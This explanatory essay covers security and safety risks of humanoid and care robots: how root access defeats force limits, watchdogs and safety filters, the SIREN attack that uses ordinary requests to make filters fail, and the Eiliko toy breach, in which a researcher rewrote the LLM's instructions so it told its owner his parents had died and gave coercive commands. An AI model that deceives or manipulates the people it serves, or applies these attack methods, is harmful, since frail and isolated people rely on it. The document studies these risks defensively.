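The strongest public claims that a humanoid robot could injure someone come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture*). He alleges that he warned executives that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that this claim concerns tests of the Figure 02 model, and that Figure wants to sell robots to households.

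Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also alleges a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel says Figure dismissed him in September 2025 after he raised safety complaints. He also claims that executives "gutted" his safety plan to speed up deployment and secure funding (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

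Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. No ruling on the claims is publicly known. Gruendel was well placed to see the test results, but he is seeking damages. Figure's records of impact forces would show how strong the robot is, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

Neither allegation involves an intruder. If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, the robot's protections failed to restrain an arm during an ordinary fault. Someone who controlled the robot's software could try to cause the same movement on purpose.

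### Which protections root access can change

A home robot may have an emergency stop, limits on force and speed, and a safety filter. It may also have a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if a regular signal stops arriving, for example because a program has crashed.

How well each safety system protects against an intruder depends on where it runs. Designs vary between products, so the table shows common arrangements.

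| Protection | Where it runs | What root access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop that cuts the motors' power | A switch in the power circuit | Nothing through software |
| Emergency stop sent as a message | The onboard computer, sometimes by way of the cloud | Discard, delay or fake the message |
| Force or speed limit stored as a setting | The onboard computer | Raise or delete the limit |
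| Force or speed limit in the motor controllers | The controllers' own firmware | Change it if the controllers accept new settings or firmware from the onboard computer |
| Weak motor, slipping clutch or other mechanical limit | The mechanism | Nothing, though an attacker can still use all the strength that remains |
| Watchdog | The onboard computer or a separate chip | Keep sending the expected signal while the robot misbehaves |
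| Safety filter | Usually the onboard computer | Switch it off, change its settings or give it false distances |

A robot with four of these protections could lose them all at once if they all run on the computer that the intruder controls. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A manufacturer that counts safety functions without checking whether they depend on the same components will overestimate the robot's safety.

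The watchdog, for example, protects well against accidents but poorly against intruders. It halts the robot when a program crashes and stops sending its signal, but an intruder has good reason to keep the signal going.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much protection good external equipment can provide around a real humanoid. The researchers, from the German engineering company Siemens, had a Unitree G1 EDU carry small cubes between two stations in an area of about 3 m by 1.5 m. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. If a person crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio.

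Up to that point, every part could in principle meet the highest grade for machine safety. But the command then went to a program on the G1's ordinary Linux computer, and that program signaled the balancing software to make the robot stand still. The computer isn't built for safety functions, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails. Ding and colleagues therefore decline to claim that the whole system is safe to a certified standard.

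Ding and colleagues compare the G1's stop command with a Siemens design for ordinary machines, in which two switches cut the power. Those switches have a calculated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 per billion hours, or about one in 79,000 years. The G1 has no such figure. Such a figure would cover only accidental faults, and an intruder with root access could probably discard the stop command. Ding and colleagues didn't study attackers, but the UniBLEed flaws gave root access to the computer that runs the G1's motors.

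### When stopping causes the injury

For most machines, cutting the power is the safest thing to do. A robot vacuum that loses power stays where it is, but a walking humanoid falls over because it needs its motors and software to balance. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, meaning that the robot can't reach a safe state by switching off.

This undermines the only emergency stop in the table that an intruder with root access can't disable, a switch that cuts power to the motors. The switch stops the intruder from steering the robot, but it also drops the 30 kg machine onto anyone beside it. Cutting the power may still be the better choice if the robot is holding a knife, but the person at the button would have about a second to decide.

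The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot keeps its power and comes to a balanced standstill. Ding and colleagues found that the G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to do this after receiving the command. The time depends partly on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but mid-step it first has to put its foot down in a suitable place. Braking too hard can make it fall.

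They add the other delays and get a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which assumes a normal radio delay. If the radio link takes as long as the system permits before the watchdog acts, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so someone could cover about 2 m before the robot stopped, which is more than the width of many kitchens.

The researchers also cut the connection to the robot in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The trials also tested only the loss of a signal, which the watchdog is designed to handle, and don't show what happens if someone interferes with the balancing software.

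An attacker could also trigger the stop deliberately. In a system like this one, they could do so by jamming the radio, without root access. In a factory, a stop delays work, but if a humanoid freezes while steadying an old man on the stairs, he loses his support.

Lifting is worse, because neither a powered nor an unpowered stop is safe. Suppose a robot is helping a 60 kg man out of a chair. If its arms go limp, he may fall 0.4 m, which releases about 235 J, mostly into his hip or back. If brakes lock the arms, he may hang half-upright with an arm pressing on his ribs, and he may be unable to free himself or reach the button. The safe action is to lower him slowly, but that requires working motors, sensors and software, which an intruder may control.

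An emergency stop protects a trapped person only if someone can reach it, and a person who lives alone with a care robot has no one else nearby to press it. In 2021, an engineer at a Tesla factory in Texas was working on three robots that he believed were off, but one was still running and pinned him against a surface, digging its claws into his back and arm. He got free after a colleague pressed an emergency stop, according to Fortune (2023), which cites a report by The Information based on two unnamed witnesses. Tesla didn't respond to Fortune, though it had reported to the county that a robot had cut a worker.

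### A safety filter in one dimension

Safety filters seem to offer a way around the problem of stopping, because they slow the robot down before it gets too close. A simple filter can work with a single rule:

approach speed ≤ λ(d − d_min)

Here d is the distance to the person, d_min is the smallest distance the robot should keep, and λ sets how quickly the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer. If d is 0.2 m, d_min is 0.1 m and λ is 10 per second, the robot may approach at up to 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1 m/s.

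With perfect sensors and motors, the robot never crosses the margin. The rule lowers the robot's speed limit as it gets closer. After a tenth of a second, the robot is 3.7 cm from the margin and can move at no more than 0.37 m/s, and it keeps slowing down.

Now suppose the robot reacts 0.15 seconds late, because the distance reading is old or the motors are slow. It continues at 1 m/s, covers 0.15 m and ends up 5 cm from the person, halfway into the margin. At that speed, it would hit them 0.05 seconds later.

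Starting further away doesn't help if the robot always uses the full permitted speed. During a delay of τ seconds it travels λ(d − d_min)τ, which exceeds the available room whenever λτ is greater than 1. With λ at 10 per second, any delay over 0.1 seconds breaches the margin. Halving λ doubles the delay the robot can tolerate but also halves its speed near people. If the G1's slowest measured stop of one second is treated as a delay, which is a crude approximation, λ could be no higher than 1 per second. The robot could then approach a person 20 cm away at only 0.1 m/s, which is very slow for handing over a glass.

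An intruder with root access could raise λ, set the margin to zero or bypass the filter. Falsifying the distance is subtler, because the filter would still apply the rule correctly to the wrong number, and its record would show that the robot had obeyed the rule. If the robot is 0.2 m from someone's chest and the intruder adds 0.3 m to the reading, the rule permits 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s would then reach the person in 0.2 seconds without slowing down and hit them with the force of about 650 N calculated above.

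The error doesn't need to be that large. If the intruder adds exactly 0.1 m, the same as the margin, the robot slows to a stop just as it touches the person. With a larger error, it is still moving when it makes contact. Subtracting 0.1 m makes the robot stop 0.2 m away, so the person never gets the glass.

### SIREN and harm through ordinary requests

A filter can also fail when nobody has tampered with it and all its distances are correct. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Not an Accident* with requests that any user could make. In their example, a hospital robot is bringing a patient medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water as well. Both tasks are harmless, but fetching the water first can leave the robot in a position from which the medicine delivery goes wrong.

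The attack works because these filters plan only one step ahead. Suppose a robot's arm can move safely past an obstacle from one point to another. The attacker tells it to go to a third point first, which is also safe. But from there, the arm approaches its original destination along a different path, with the elbow bent differently or the hand moving faster, and the filter may intervene too late to avoid the obstacle.

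The researchers tested seven filters. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) activates once the robot is too close to something and makes it retreat at a fixed rate. The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm makes the robot retreat faster the further it has intruded. A control barrier function, such as the simple rule worked through above, acts all the time. The other four filters are versions of these three that loosen the requirements when no possible movement can meet them all.

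All seven filters can fail if the required retreat is too slow, because the arm's momentum carries it into the obstacle, or too fast, because the motors can't deliver it and the filter finds no acceptable movement. In one case with SSA, the researchers gradually raised the required rate of retreat, and the attack stopped working, then worked again at higher rates. The safe settings lay in a narrow range that would be different for another task or obstacle.

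To show that such attacks exist, Bao and colleagues simulated tasks with one obstacle and searched for an extra destination that would cause a failure. They found a valid attack on each of the seven filters. They also chose where to put the obstacle, which a visitor to someone's kitchen usually can't do unnoticed. The paper lists the clearance of the original movements as 0.02 to 0.27 cm, which would mean the arm passed within 3 mm of the obstacle even without an attack. The unit may be a misprint for metres, since a real arm later completed an original movement without touching anything.

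The researchers then repeated one randomly chosen attack for each filter on a real Unitree G1, and saw the same kind of failure in all seven cases. In the case they describe in detail, the arm completed the original task without touching the obstacle, but hit it after the extra request. They used only the robot's upper body and stationary obstacles, partly because a collision could ruin a $50,000 machine. No person was in the way, and they don't report contact forces.

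The researchers wrote a program called SIREN to find attacks automatically. It tries requests in a simulator and concentrates on the areas where earlier requests came closest to causing a failure. According to the paper's abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as random guessing, but the introduction gives 1.86 times. The results support the lower figure, with 3,277 attacks for SIREN and 1,760 for random guessing.

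The number of scenarios is also inconsistent, with 35 in the text and 40 in the results table. The table's percentages fit 40 scenarios with 125 attempts each, since 3,277 out of 5,000 is the reported 65.5%. These slips don't affect the main finding, but they suggest that the paper needs more checking.

The researchers included only scenarios in which they already knew an attack would work. Random guessing found at least one attack in every scenario and succeeded in 35.2% of attempts, which suggests that an attacker hardly needs a clever program where an attack is possible. The researchers say they can't estimate how often an attack would be possible in an arbitrary home. Their definition of failure also includes a robot that gets stuck and runs out of time, so some of the 3,277 attacks may have caused no collision.

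Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which filter the robot uses, how its maker has set it, where the obstacles are, and what task the robot is about to do. Someone could learn the settings by buying the same model and reverse-engineering its software. A former partner or a regular visitor would know the furniture layout and the daily routine. But homes are untidy, and a chair moved by 20 cm might spoil the attack. The study also leaves out errors in the robot's perception, which could make an attack fail or cause an unplanned collision.

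The attack works only if the robot lets a new request interrupt a scheduled task. Bao and colleagues assume that it does, and don't specify how the attacker gets the request accepted. They also state that the seven filters are still being validated in industry and that no maker has built them into its humanoids as standard. So the study doesn't show that any household robot on sale is vulnerable.

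SIREN would mainly be useful to an attacker who can only give the robot tasks, such as a guest or a relative with the app, because someone with root access could cause a collision more simply. The robot's records would show only legitimate requests, so an investigator would have trouble telling an attack from an accident.

The researchers suggest halting the robot if it collides with something but, citing Ding and colleagues, note that an ordinary emergency stop could make a humanoid fall. More practically, they suggest forbidding new requests from interrupting a scheduled task. This would make a warehouse somewhat less efficient, but a home robot that followed the rule strictly would finish delivering tea before helping a woman calling from the bathroom floor.

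## How could a compromised care robot harm someone without touching them?

In 2026 a security researcher remotely altered a palm-sized toy robot called Eiliko, and it falsely told its owner, a reporter who knew about the test, that his parents had died in a car accident. The toy isn't strong enough to physically hurt anyone, so a force limit or an emergency stop would have made no difference. A compromised robot can also do harm by changing or withholding care that someone relies on, or by giving a stranger what it has recorded about a household.

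### How Eiliko works and what the researcher could read

The Chinese company Energize Lab sells two robots with similar names, Eilik and Eiliko. Notebookcheck's *Eiliko* describes Eiliko as the smaller successor to Eilik, a desktop companion from 2023. Eiliko clips onto a bag, and owners chat with it over Wi-Fi. An Eilik that works offline leaves no conversations on a server to steal. But Energize Lab also sells an "Eilik AI Station", and Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* counts conversations with both robots in the leak, so some Eilik owners had probably connected theirs to the cloud.

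The Eiliko toy sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, where software turns it into text and passes it to Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The servers convert Qwen's answer into speech and send it back. Every night, the system also analysed the day's conversations to build a profile of each household. Cybernews reports that these profiles had 24 categories of information, including names, ages, addresses and family relationships.

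Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums in February, bought an Eiliko on a trip to Japan and examined its app. Every server address in the app used an unencrypted connection, and some of the servers accepted connections without the proof of identity that DJI's server had required.

Azdoufal could read conversations and profiles, and the email and internet addresses stored with them. The service also kept short sound recordings and photographs of children at web addresses that anyone could open. Clubic reports that Energize Lab's own privacy policy required the company to delete the recordings as soon as it had processed them.

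One profile described Lucy, a 52-year-old customer service worker, as kind and hardworking, and said she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated", according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge. When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he found passages in which users had asked about death.

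The Verge reported that 13 million conversations were leaked, while Cybernews, working from Azdoufal's own report, put the number at about 8.3 million. Cybernews doesn't explain the difference, but it ties its figure to readable text in one Alibaba database, so The Verge may have included other data stores, counted later or defined a conversation differently. With about 68,000 active robots, the totals average roughly 190 and 120 conversations per robot, and both are plausible. "More than 8 million" is the safer figure for now.

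The number of children is clearer. TechSpot reports more than 31,000 children's profiles, and *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026) says this was nearly half of all profiles. Clubic applies the figure to the United States alone, probably a misreading, since Cybernews gives almost 32,000 for the whole system.

Cybernews also reports that Energize Lab had made about 171,000 robots, of which 61,500 to 68,000 had connected to the cloud within the past year. Azdoufal counted 103,956 household internet addresses for Eiliko alone. Some homes may have been counted more than once, because internet providers often change a household's address.

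### The false news and what the robot still refused

Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but within minutes Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation.

Azdoufal hadn't changed what the robot said at that point. A language model can produce a comforting sentence about privacy without any information about how its maker stores the conversation. A robot's assurance is therefore not evidence that it is secure, even if nobody has tampered with it.

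Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory of its owner and the way its language model responded. The robot called Hollister "Martha", told him his parents had died and insisted that the Earth was flat. When he mentioned what a teacher had said, it told him to believe the robot instead of the teacher. Hollister knew about the test, so it shows what an attacker could make the robot say, but not whether an unsuspecting owner would believe it.

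Some safeguards still worked. The altered toy robot warned Hollister not to get into a stranger's car. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic, which neither repeated the false claim nor corrected it. But in a later test, after Hollister had reconnected the robot to the internet, it gave him sexually explicit, coercive commands.

The surviving safeguards offer little protection against a determined attacker. Cybernews reports that Azdoufal could also switch the robot to an AI model of his choice, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions for its personality. An attacker could choose a model that refuses fewer requests. The maker kept these settings on its servers, so an expert who took the toy apart might have found nothing wrong.

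Azdoufal says an attacker could have changed every active robot at once. He didn't try this, but the claim is plausible because all the robots depend on the same servers. Other intruders had already got into one of Energize Lab's servers, which it shared with two organisations in Pakistan. They had installed malicious software through a college's website in March 2026. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but there was no evidence that they had replaced it.

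Energize Lab barely responded before the findings became public. Clubic reports that The Verge wrote to ten of the company's email addresses over more than a month and got only an automated message and a vague promise to tell the technical team. Azdoufal gave the company 72 hours to act, but long after that deadline, 42 of the 44 flaws he could check remotely were still unfixed. On 15 October, nine entries for the robots were added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, four of them critical.

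The company later apologised, according to TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, which relays a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye. The company said it had closed outside access to its systems, disabled remote changes to the robots' answers and suspended their long-term memory. No independent check of these changes is known. Suspending the memory removes one thing an attacker could alter, but a robot may then no longer remember its owner's name.

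### Would people believe a compromised robot?

A compromised care robot could falsely tell someone that the nurse has cancelled today's visit. Few adults would believe a toy that said the Earth is flat, but they would find this claim much harder to doubt, especially if the robot has been right about the nurse all year.

Suppose a robot has given a woman two correct medicine reminders a day for a year, or 730 in all. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a track record, puts the chance that the next one will also be correct at (730 + 1)/(730 + 2), or 99.9%. She would be sensible to trust it. But the formula applies only if the robot produces the next reminder in the same way as the others, and an intruder can suddenly change that. She is then more likely to follow a false reminder because the earlier ones were correct.

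*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on this subject, held at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, first going the wrong way with half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. The participants had come in through a door marked with exit signs, but the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost.

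With 26 participants, that result is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 11%. They had also volunteered for a university study, so they may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

That objection is weaker for a field experiment at Harvard, because its participants were passers-by. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask to be let in. Three of 16 people on their own let it in, as did 10 of 14 groups. When the robot seemed to be delivering food for an invented company, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. Eight people had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and seven of them let it in anyway.

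The samples are small, so 16 out of 21 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 92%. But the difference between the plain robot and the delivery robot is too large to be explained by chance alone. It seems to have mattered a great deal that the delivery robot had a believable reason to be there, and a care robot always has such a reason.

People may do what a robot asks even after noticing that something is wrong with it. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) studied 40 people with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice onto a plant. People who had seen the mistakes considered the robot less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. Their decision depended more on the request itself,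 for example on whether they could undo its effects.

Children may be easier to influence than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked people to compare the lengths of lines while three small humanoid robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer. The robots had no significant effect on the adults. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right when alone but 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. One toy at home can't create the pressure of a group of three, but a child knows that toy far better than the children in the experiment knew the robots.

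A robot's body may also make its words more convincing. Elizabeth Broadbent, who studies robots in health care, told The Robot Report that users rated ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people, as more competent even though the content was the same. She attributed this to its more human-like design. That gives an intruder speaking through the robot more credibility to start with than a text message from an unknown number would, although rating a robot as competent isn't the same as believing a lie it tells.

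None of these four experiments followed frail people living with a robot for months. Longer experience could make them more cautious as they learn what the robot gets wrong, or less cautious, as Laplace's formula suggests. The experiments also measured what people did, which can differ from what they believed. Someone might open a door for a robot out of politeness but still phone their daughter before believing the robot's claim that she had been in an accident.

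A realistic test is difficult for ethical reasons, since no researcher should tell a lonely 85-year-old that her son has died. Researchers could instead ask people to agree in advance to occasional harmless errors from the robot over several months, such as the wrong day for the rubbish collection, and then count how often participants notice the errors and how often they check with someone.

### Wrong reminders and silent alarms

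A small change to a robot's medicine reminders could harm the person it cares for. In a hypothetical attack, an intruder changes a weekly reminder to a daily one, and the robot delivers it in its usual voice. Some medicines are safe once a week but dangerous every day, and patients have died after taking them daily by mistake. The intruder also makes the robot report to the family's app that everything is normal.

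The danger of a false reminder to take extra tablets depends on how the tablets are supplied. If a pharmacist fills a box with one compartment for each day, that day's compartment holds no extra tablets. With a bottle of 30, the woman could take as many as the reminder told her to. A robot that releases the tablets itself would be riskier still, because she might have no label to check its instructions against.

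A suppressed fall alarm could leave someone lying on the floor without help, and it is hard to notice because a working alarm is silent nearly all the time. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) reports on 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge, England, who were followed for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 53 of those were unable to get up after at least one fall. Twenty lay on the floor for an hour or more. A long time on the floor was strongly associated with serious injury, admission to hospital and a later move into long-term care.

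Many of the participants had alarms to call for help but didn't use them in most of the falls that left them on the floor for a long time. This is a good argument for robots that detect falls automatically, but people may then come to depend on a detector that somebody can switch off remotely.

The study recorded 265 falls in a year, or about 2.4 per person. If an intruder silenced the fall detectors of 10,000 people with the same rate of falls for one week, about 460 falls would happen in that time. Most robot owners would be younger and steadier than these participants, and many people who fell would get up or have someone with them. Even so, silencing the detectors across a fleet for a week could leave many people on the floor, though it would probably do no harm in any one home.

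Older alarms, which weren't robots, have already failed in this way by accident. When British phone companies moved customers from copper lines to digital ones, some people didn't learn that their alarms had stopped working until they tried to call for help. After serious incidents, the companies agreed in December 2023 to pause forced moves to digital lines.

An intruder can trigger so many false alarms that caregivers stop responding to real ones. If a fall detector correctly reported one fall a month and an intruder added three false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 90 would be real. A daughter who has driven across town for the first five alarms may well wait before leaving work for the sixth, or turn off the notifications.

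### Robots locked for ransom or left without a service

Ransomware is software that blocks a machine or its data until somebody pays. In 2018 the security company IOActive demonstrated it on NAO, a small humanoid robot used mainly in teaching and research. The ransomware stopped the robot's normal work and made it demand bitcoin. The researchers used their own robot, and no ransom attack on a care robot in a home is publicly known.

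Ransomware has contributed to at least one death by delaying hospital care. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. A home robot that fetches drinks is less critical than a hospital laboratory, but hospital staff can look for another way to get a result, while a person alone at home may have only the robot.

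Companies have also withdrawn robots' services without any attack. The American company Embodied made Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told families that it was closing after a funding round fell through and that the robots would probably stop working soon. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run the service on their own computers.

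Children had come to treat Moxie as a friend, so losing it was different from having a toy break. An attacker could cause a similar loss by taking a maker's servers offline, and families would get no letter warning them beforehand.

Criminals would probably demand money from the maker rather than from each family, since the maker has more money and a fleet to protect. That doesn't help the families much, because they can't make the maker pay or repair its servers, and the maker may have already gone out of business.

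### What a stranger could do with a household profile

A fraudster who read Lucy's profile would know to approach her as a patient friend and to discourage her from consulting relatives, whom she already finds hard to trust. TechSpot notes that such details could help attackers find and manipulate victims. With a searchable database, they can also search for the word "isolated" instead of phoning thousands of people to find a lonely one.

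No fraud using Eiliko's data is publicly known, but fraud against older people is already common. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Most of that crime doesn't require a robot. A stolen profile would make existing types of fraud more convincing, and a fraudster who also controlled the robot could use it to vouch for the caller.

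The clearest precedent for extortion comes from Finland, where an attacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo. In October 2020, after failing to get a ransom from the company, he wrote to patients individually and demanded about €200 in bitcoin to keep their records private. A Finnish court convicted him in 2024. People don't tell a toy everything they would tell a therapist, but some of the Eiliko users had asked theirs about suicide.

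Criminals have also reached data from toys. In 2017, researchers found that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that passed voice messages between parents and children, had left its customer database open on the internet. The database held more than 800,000 accounts and gave access to about two million recordings. Intruders had already found it and left ransom demands for the company. CloudPets weren't robots, because they couldn't move by themselves, but companion robot makers store the same kind of data, and usually more of it.

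A stalker could also use a profile to find someone and learn their routine. The Eiliko profiles could include a home address, and a robot's conversations can reveal when someone goes to work, visits a clinic or expects a grandchild. Someone who has moved away from an abusive relative might give away her new address by talking to the toy. Changing her daily habits or her child's school afterwards would be harder than changing a password.

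Burglars would probably find a vacuum's map and cleaning schedule more useful than a conversation. The flaws in Shark and DJI vacuums exposed maps of real homes, but the reports on them mention no burglary. A burglar can also check whether a house is empty by ringing the doorbell, which takes no technical skill. Stolen data would be more useful to someone choosing among many homes from a distance or trying to find out which resident can't get out of bed.

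A robot can keep household data after its owner sells it. The security laboratory Modux tested the Enabot Ebo Air, a small camera robot for families and pets, for the British consumer group Which? and found that a factory reset left the owner's Wi-Fi password on the device. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* reports that an attacker already on the home Wi-Fi could also move the robot, watch through its camera and speak to the family. Enabot fixed these flaws. With a care robot, relatives can easily overlook the reset problem because they often sell or give away an older person's belongings in a hurry after a move or a death.

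### Dementia, isolation and dependence

When a robot says something strange, someone who needs care will find it harder than a healthy adult would to check the calendar, ring a friend or switch the robot off. A man with dementia may rely on the robot because he can't remember whether he has taken his tablets. If he tells a nurse that the robot said his wife was dead, she may reasonably put this down to his illness, particularly if his wife died years ago and he often asks about her.

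In Fleming and Brayne's study, cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor after a fall, which also suggests that people with poor memory or understanding are most at risk if an alarm fails to go off.

Broadbent told The Robot Report that many people in her studies compared having a robot, even a very basic one, to having another person in the house. This can be a comfort, but someone who lives alone with a compromised robot has nobody there to contradict what it tells them, and may need the robot itself to call someone and check.

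Switching off a robot could leave someone who depends on it waiting hours for a human carer, if one is available at all. Fortune (2023) reported that the United States had a shortage of human caregivers, high turnover, and a median wage of $15.43 an hour for its 4.8 million direct care workers. Greg Olsen of New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given ElliQ robots to older residents, said he couldn't instantly get a person to someone's house. He also insisted that such robots add to human care and don't replace it.

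ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, told Fortune that the robot shares only what users agree to share, and only with the people they choose. The company has also published ethical guidance for its developers on AI tools for people growing old alone at home. Berlinger (2026) and co-authors analyse this guidance, but two of them helped to write the company's documents, so the analysis is partly an insiders' account. Good guidance can keep a company from designing a manipulative companion, but it can't stop an intruder from rewriting the companion's instructions, as Azdoufal did with Eiliko.

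Older people and carers have explained in more detail what they want from such robots. For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) held 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Each group consisted of older people, relatives and friends who care for them, or paid carers. They discussed invented disputes over how a robot should be used in an older person's home, for example when safety or privacy conflicted with the person's wishes.

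Participants tended to agree that the older person's right to decide should often, but not always, come first. They preferred persuasion and compromise to having the robot overrule its owner. They also saw value in an agreement about the robot's role before it arrives in the home.

If a carer's account can override the robot's owner, an intruder or an abusive relative could misuse it. They could also misuse the robot's ability to persuade. If a robot is allowed to gently press a reluctant man to drink more water or go for a walk, he will be used to giving in to it, and he can't tell from its voice when someone else chose the request.

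## Why can one compromised robot endanger a whole connected home?

A silenced fall alarm does less harm if a neighbour, a daily visitor or a second alarm would also reveal that something is wrong. A household that gives one robot several jobs may lose these backups. The robot then becomes a single point of failure for the home, as a manufacturer's server can be for a fleet of robots.

Besides care robots, Hashemi and Hung list home robots that watch the house for intruders and act as smart-home assistants. A robot that did all three jobs would need permission to operate the locks, the heating and the burglar alarm. It is unclear how many robots already have these permissions. An ordinary vacuum needs none of them, so the problem mostly concerns care robots and humanoids.

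A compromised robot with hands may not need permission to control other devices, because it could operate them physically. A humanoid could slide back a manual bolt, which has no software to attack, and the humanoid NEO can already open a door by itself. A humanoid could also silence a smoke alarm or unplug the router. Many smart-home hubs accept a new controller only after someone presses a button on the hub, which the makers treat as proof that the owner is in the room. This keeps out a stranger on the internet unless the stranger controls a robot beside the hub. These examples are inferred from what robots can do, not from reported attacks.

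The robot may also replace visits from people. Suppose a carer used to come every day, but the family now relies on the robot and visits only on Sundays. If the robot fails to report a fall, the person who fell will wait an average of three and a half days for the next visitor, up from 12 hours.

### Four devices or one robot

In this invented example, a home's smart lock, heating controller, burglar alarm and fall detector each have a 1% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised in a year is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3.9%. The chance that all four are compromised in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million.

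If one robot does all four jobs and also has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, both chances are 1%. The table shows how many homes out of a million would be affected each year.

| Arrangement | At least one job compromised | At least two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate devices | 39,404 | 592 | 0.01 |
| One robot doing all four jobs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Four devices that a robot also controls | 49,010 | 10,586 | 10,000 |

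Replacing the four devices with one robot makes a compromise about four times less likely, but it makes losing all four jobs at once a million times more likely. The average number of compromised jobs per home stays at 0.04 a year, because four devices with a 1% chance each give the same average as one robot with a 1% chance of losing all four jobs. The robot is therefore the worse choice if losing all four jobs at once does more than four times as much harm as losing one. That is probably true in a burglary, because the alarm is there in case the lock fails.

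The last row probably describes the most realistic case. A robot can't replace a lock, so the household keeps the lock and lets the robot control it. The home then has all the old risks as well as the new one.

The calculation overstates the safety of separate devices because it assumes that they fail independently. A former partner who wants to get into a particular home will try every device there. If one home in 1,000 had such an attacker, who could break into each device half the time, all four would fail in about one home in 16,000. That is still much rarer than one in 100, but thousands of times more common than one in 100 million.

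### Two alarms with a shared weakness

A second alarm adds less protection if it shares a weakness with the first. If each alarm has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that both fail that year. But suppose a tenth of each alarm's risk comes from something they share, such as the same password. That shared weakness has a 0.1% chance of disabling both. The other 0.9% of each alarm's risk is independent, which adds 0.009², or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent alarms.

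Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Because of it, adding more of the same equipment soon helps very little. A third alarm with the same weakness would reduce the chance of total failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%. One that shares nothing with the others, perhaps a pull cord on a separate phone line, would reduce it to about 0.001%.

Devices can share weaknesses even when they come from different makers. *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild* (Mazhar, 2020) analyzed internet traffic from more than 200 homes in one American metropolitan area. Most of the devices depended on a few popular cloud companies and DNS services, which translate internet names into addresses. The data is several years old, but there is no obvious reason to think this dependence has disappeared.

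Sharing a cloud company mainly makes devices more likely to fail at the same time. It doesn't necessarily let one intruder control them all. The Shark certificate, for example, worked on other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region, but not on every product that used Amazon's servers. An outage could disable two alarms that share a cloud company, but an intruder might still have to break into each maker's system separately.

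### From the robot to the lock and the alarm

If the robot has no permission to control the lock, an intruder would have to get from the robot to the home network, and from there to the lock and the alarm. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this path, but on different machines.

Taking over the robot is the best-established step. In a live test for The Verge, Andreas Makris took control of a Yarbo mower outside a family home in upstate New York while he was in Germany, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*. The Wi-Fi passwords he could read are of little use to someone out of the router's range, but the mower is already connected to the Wi-Fi.

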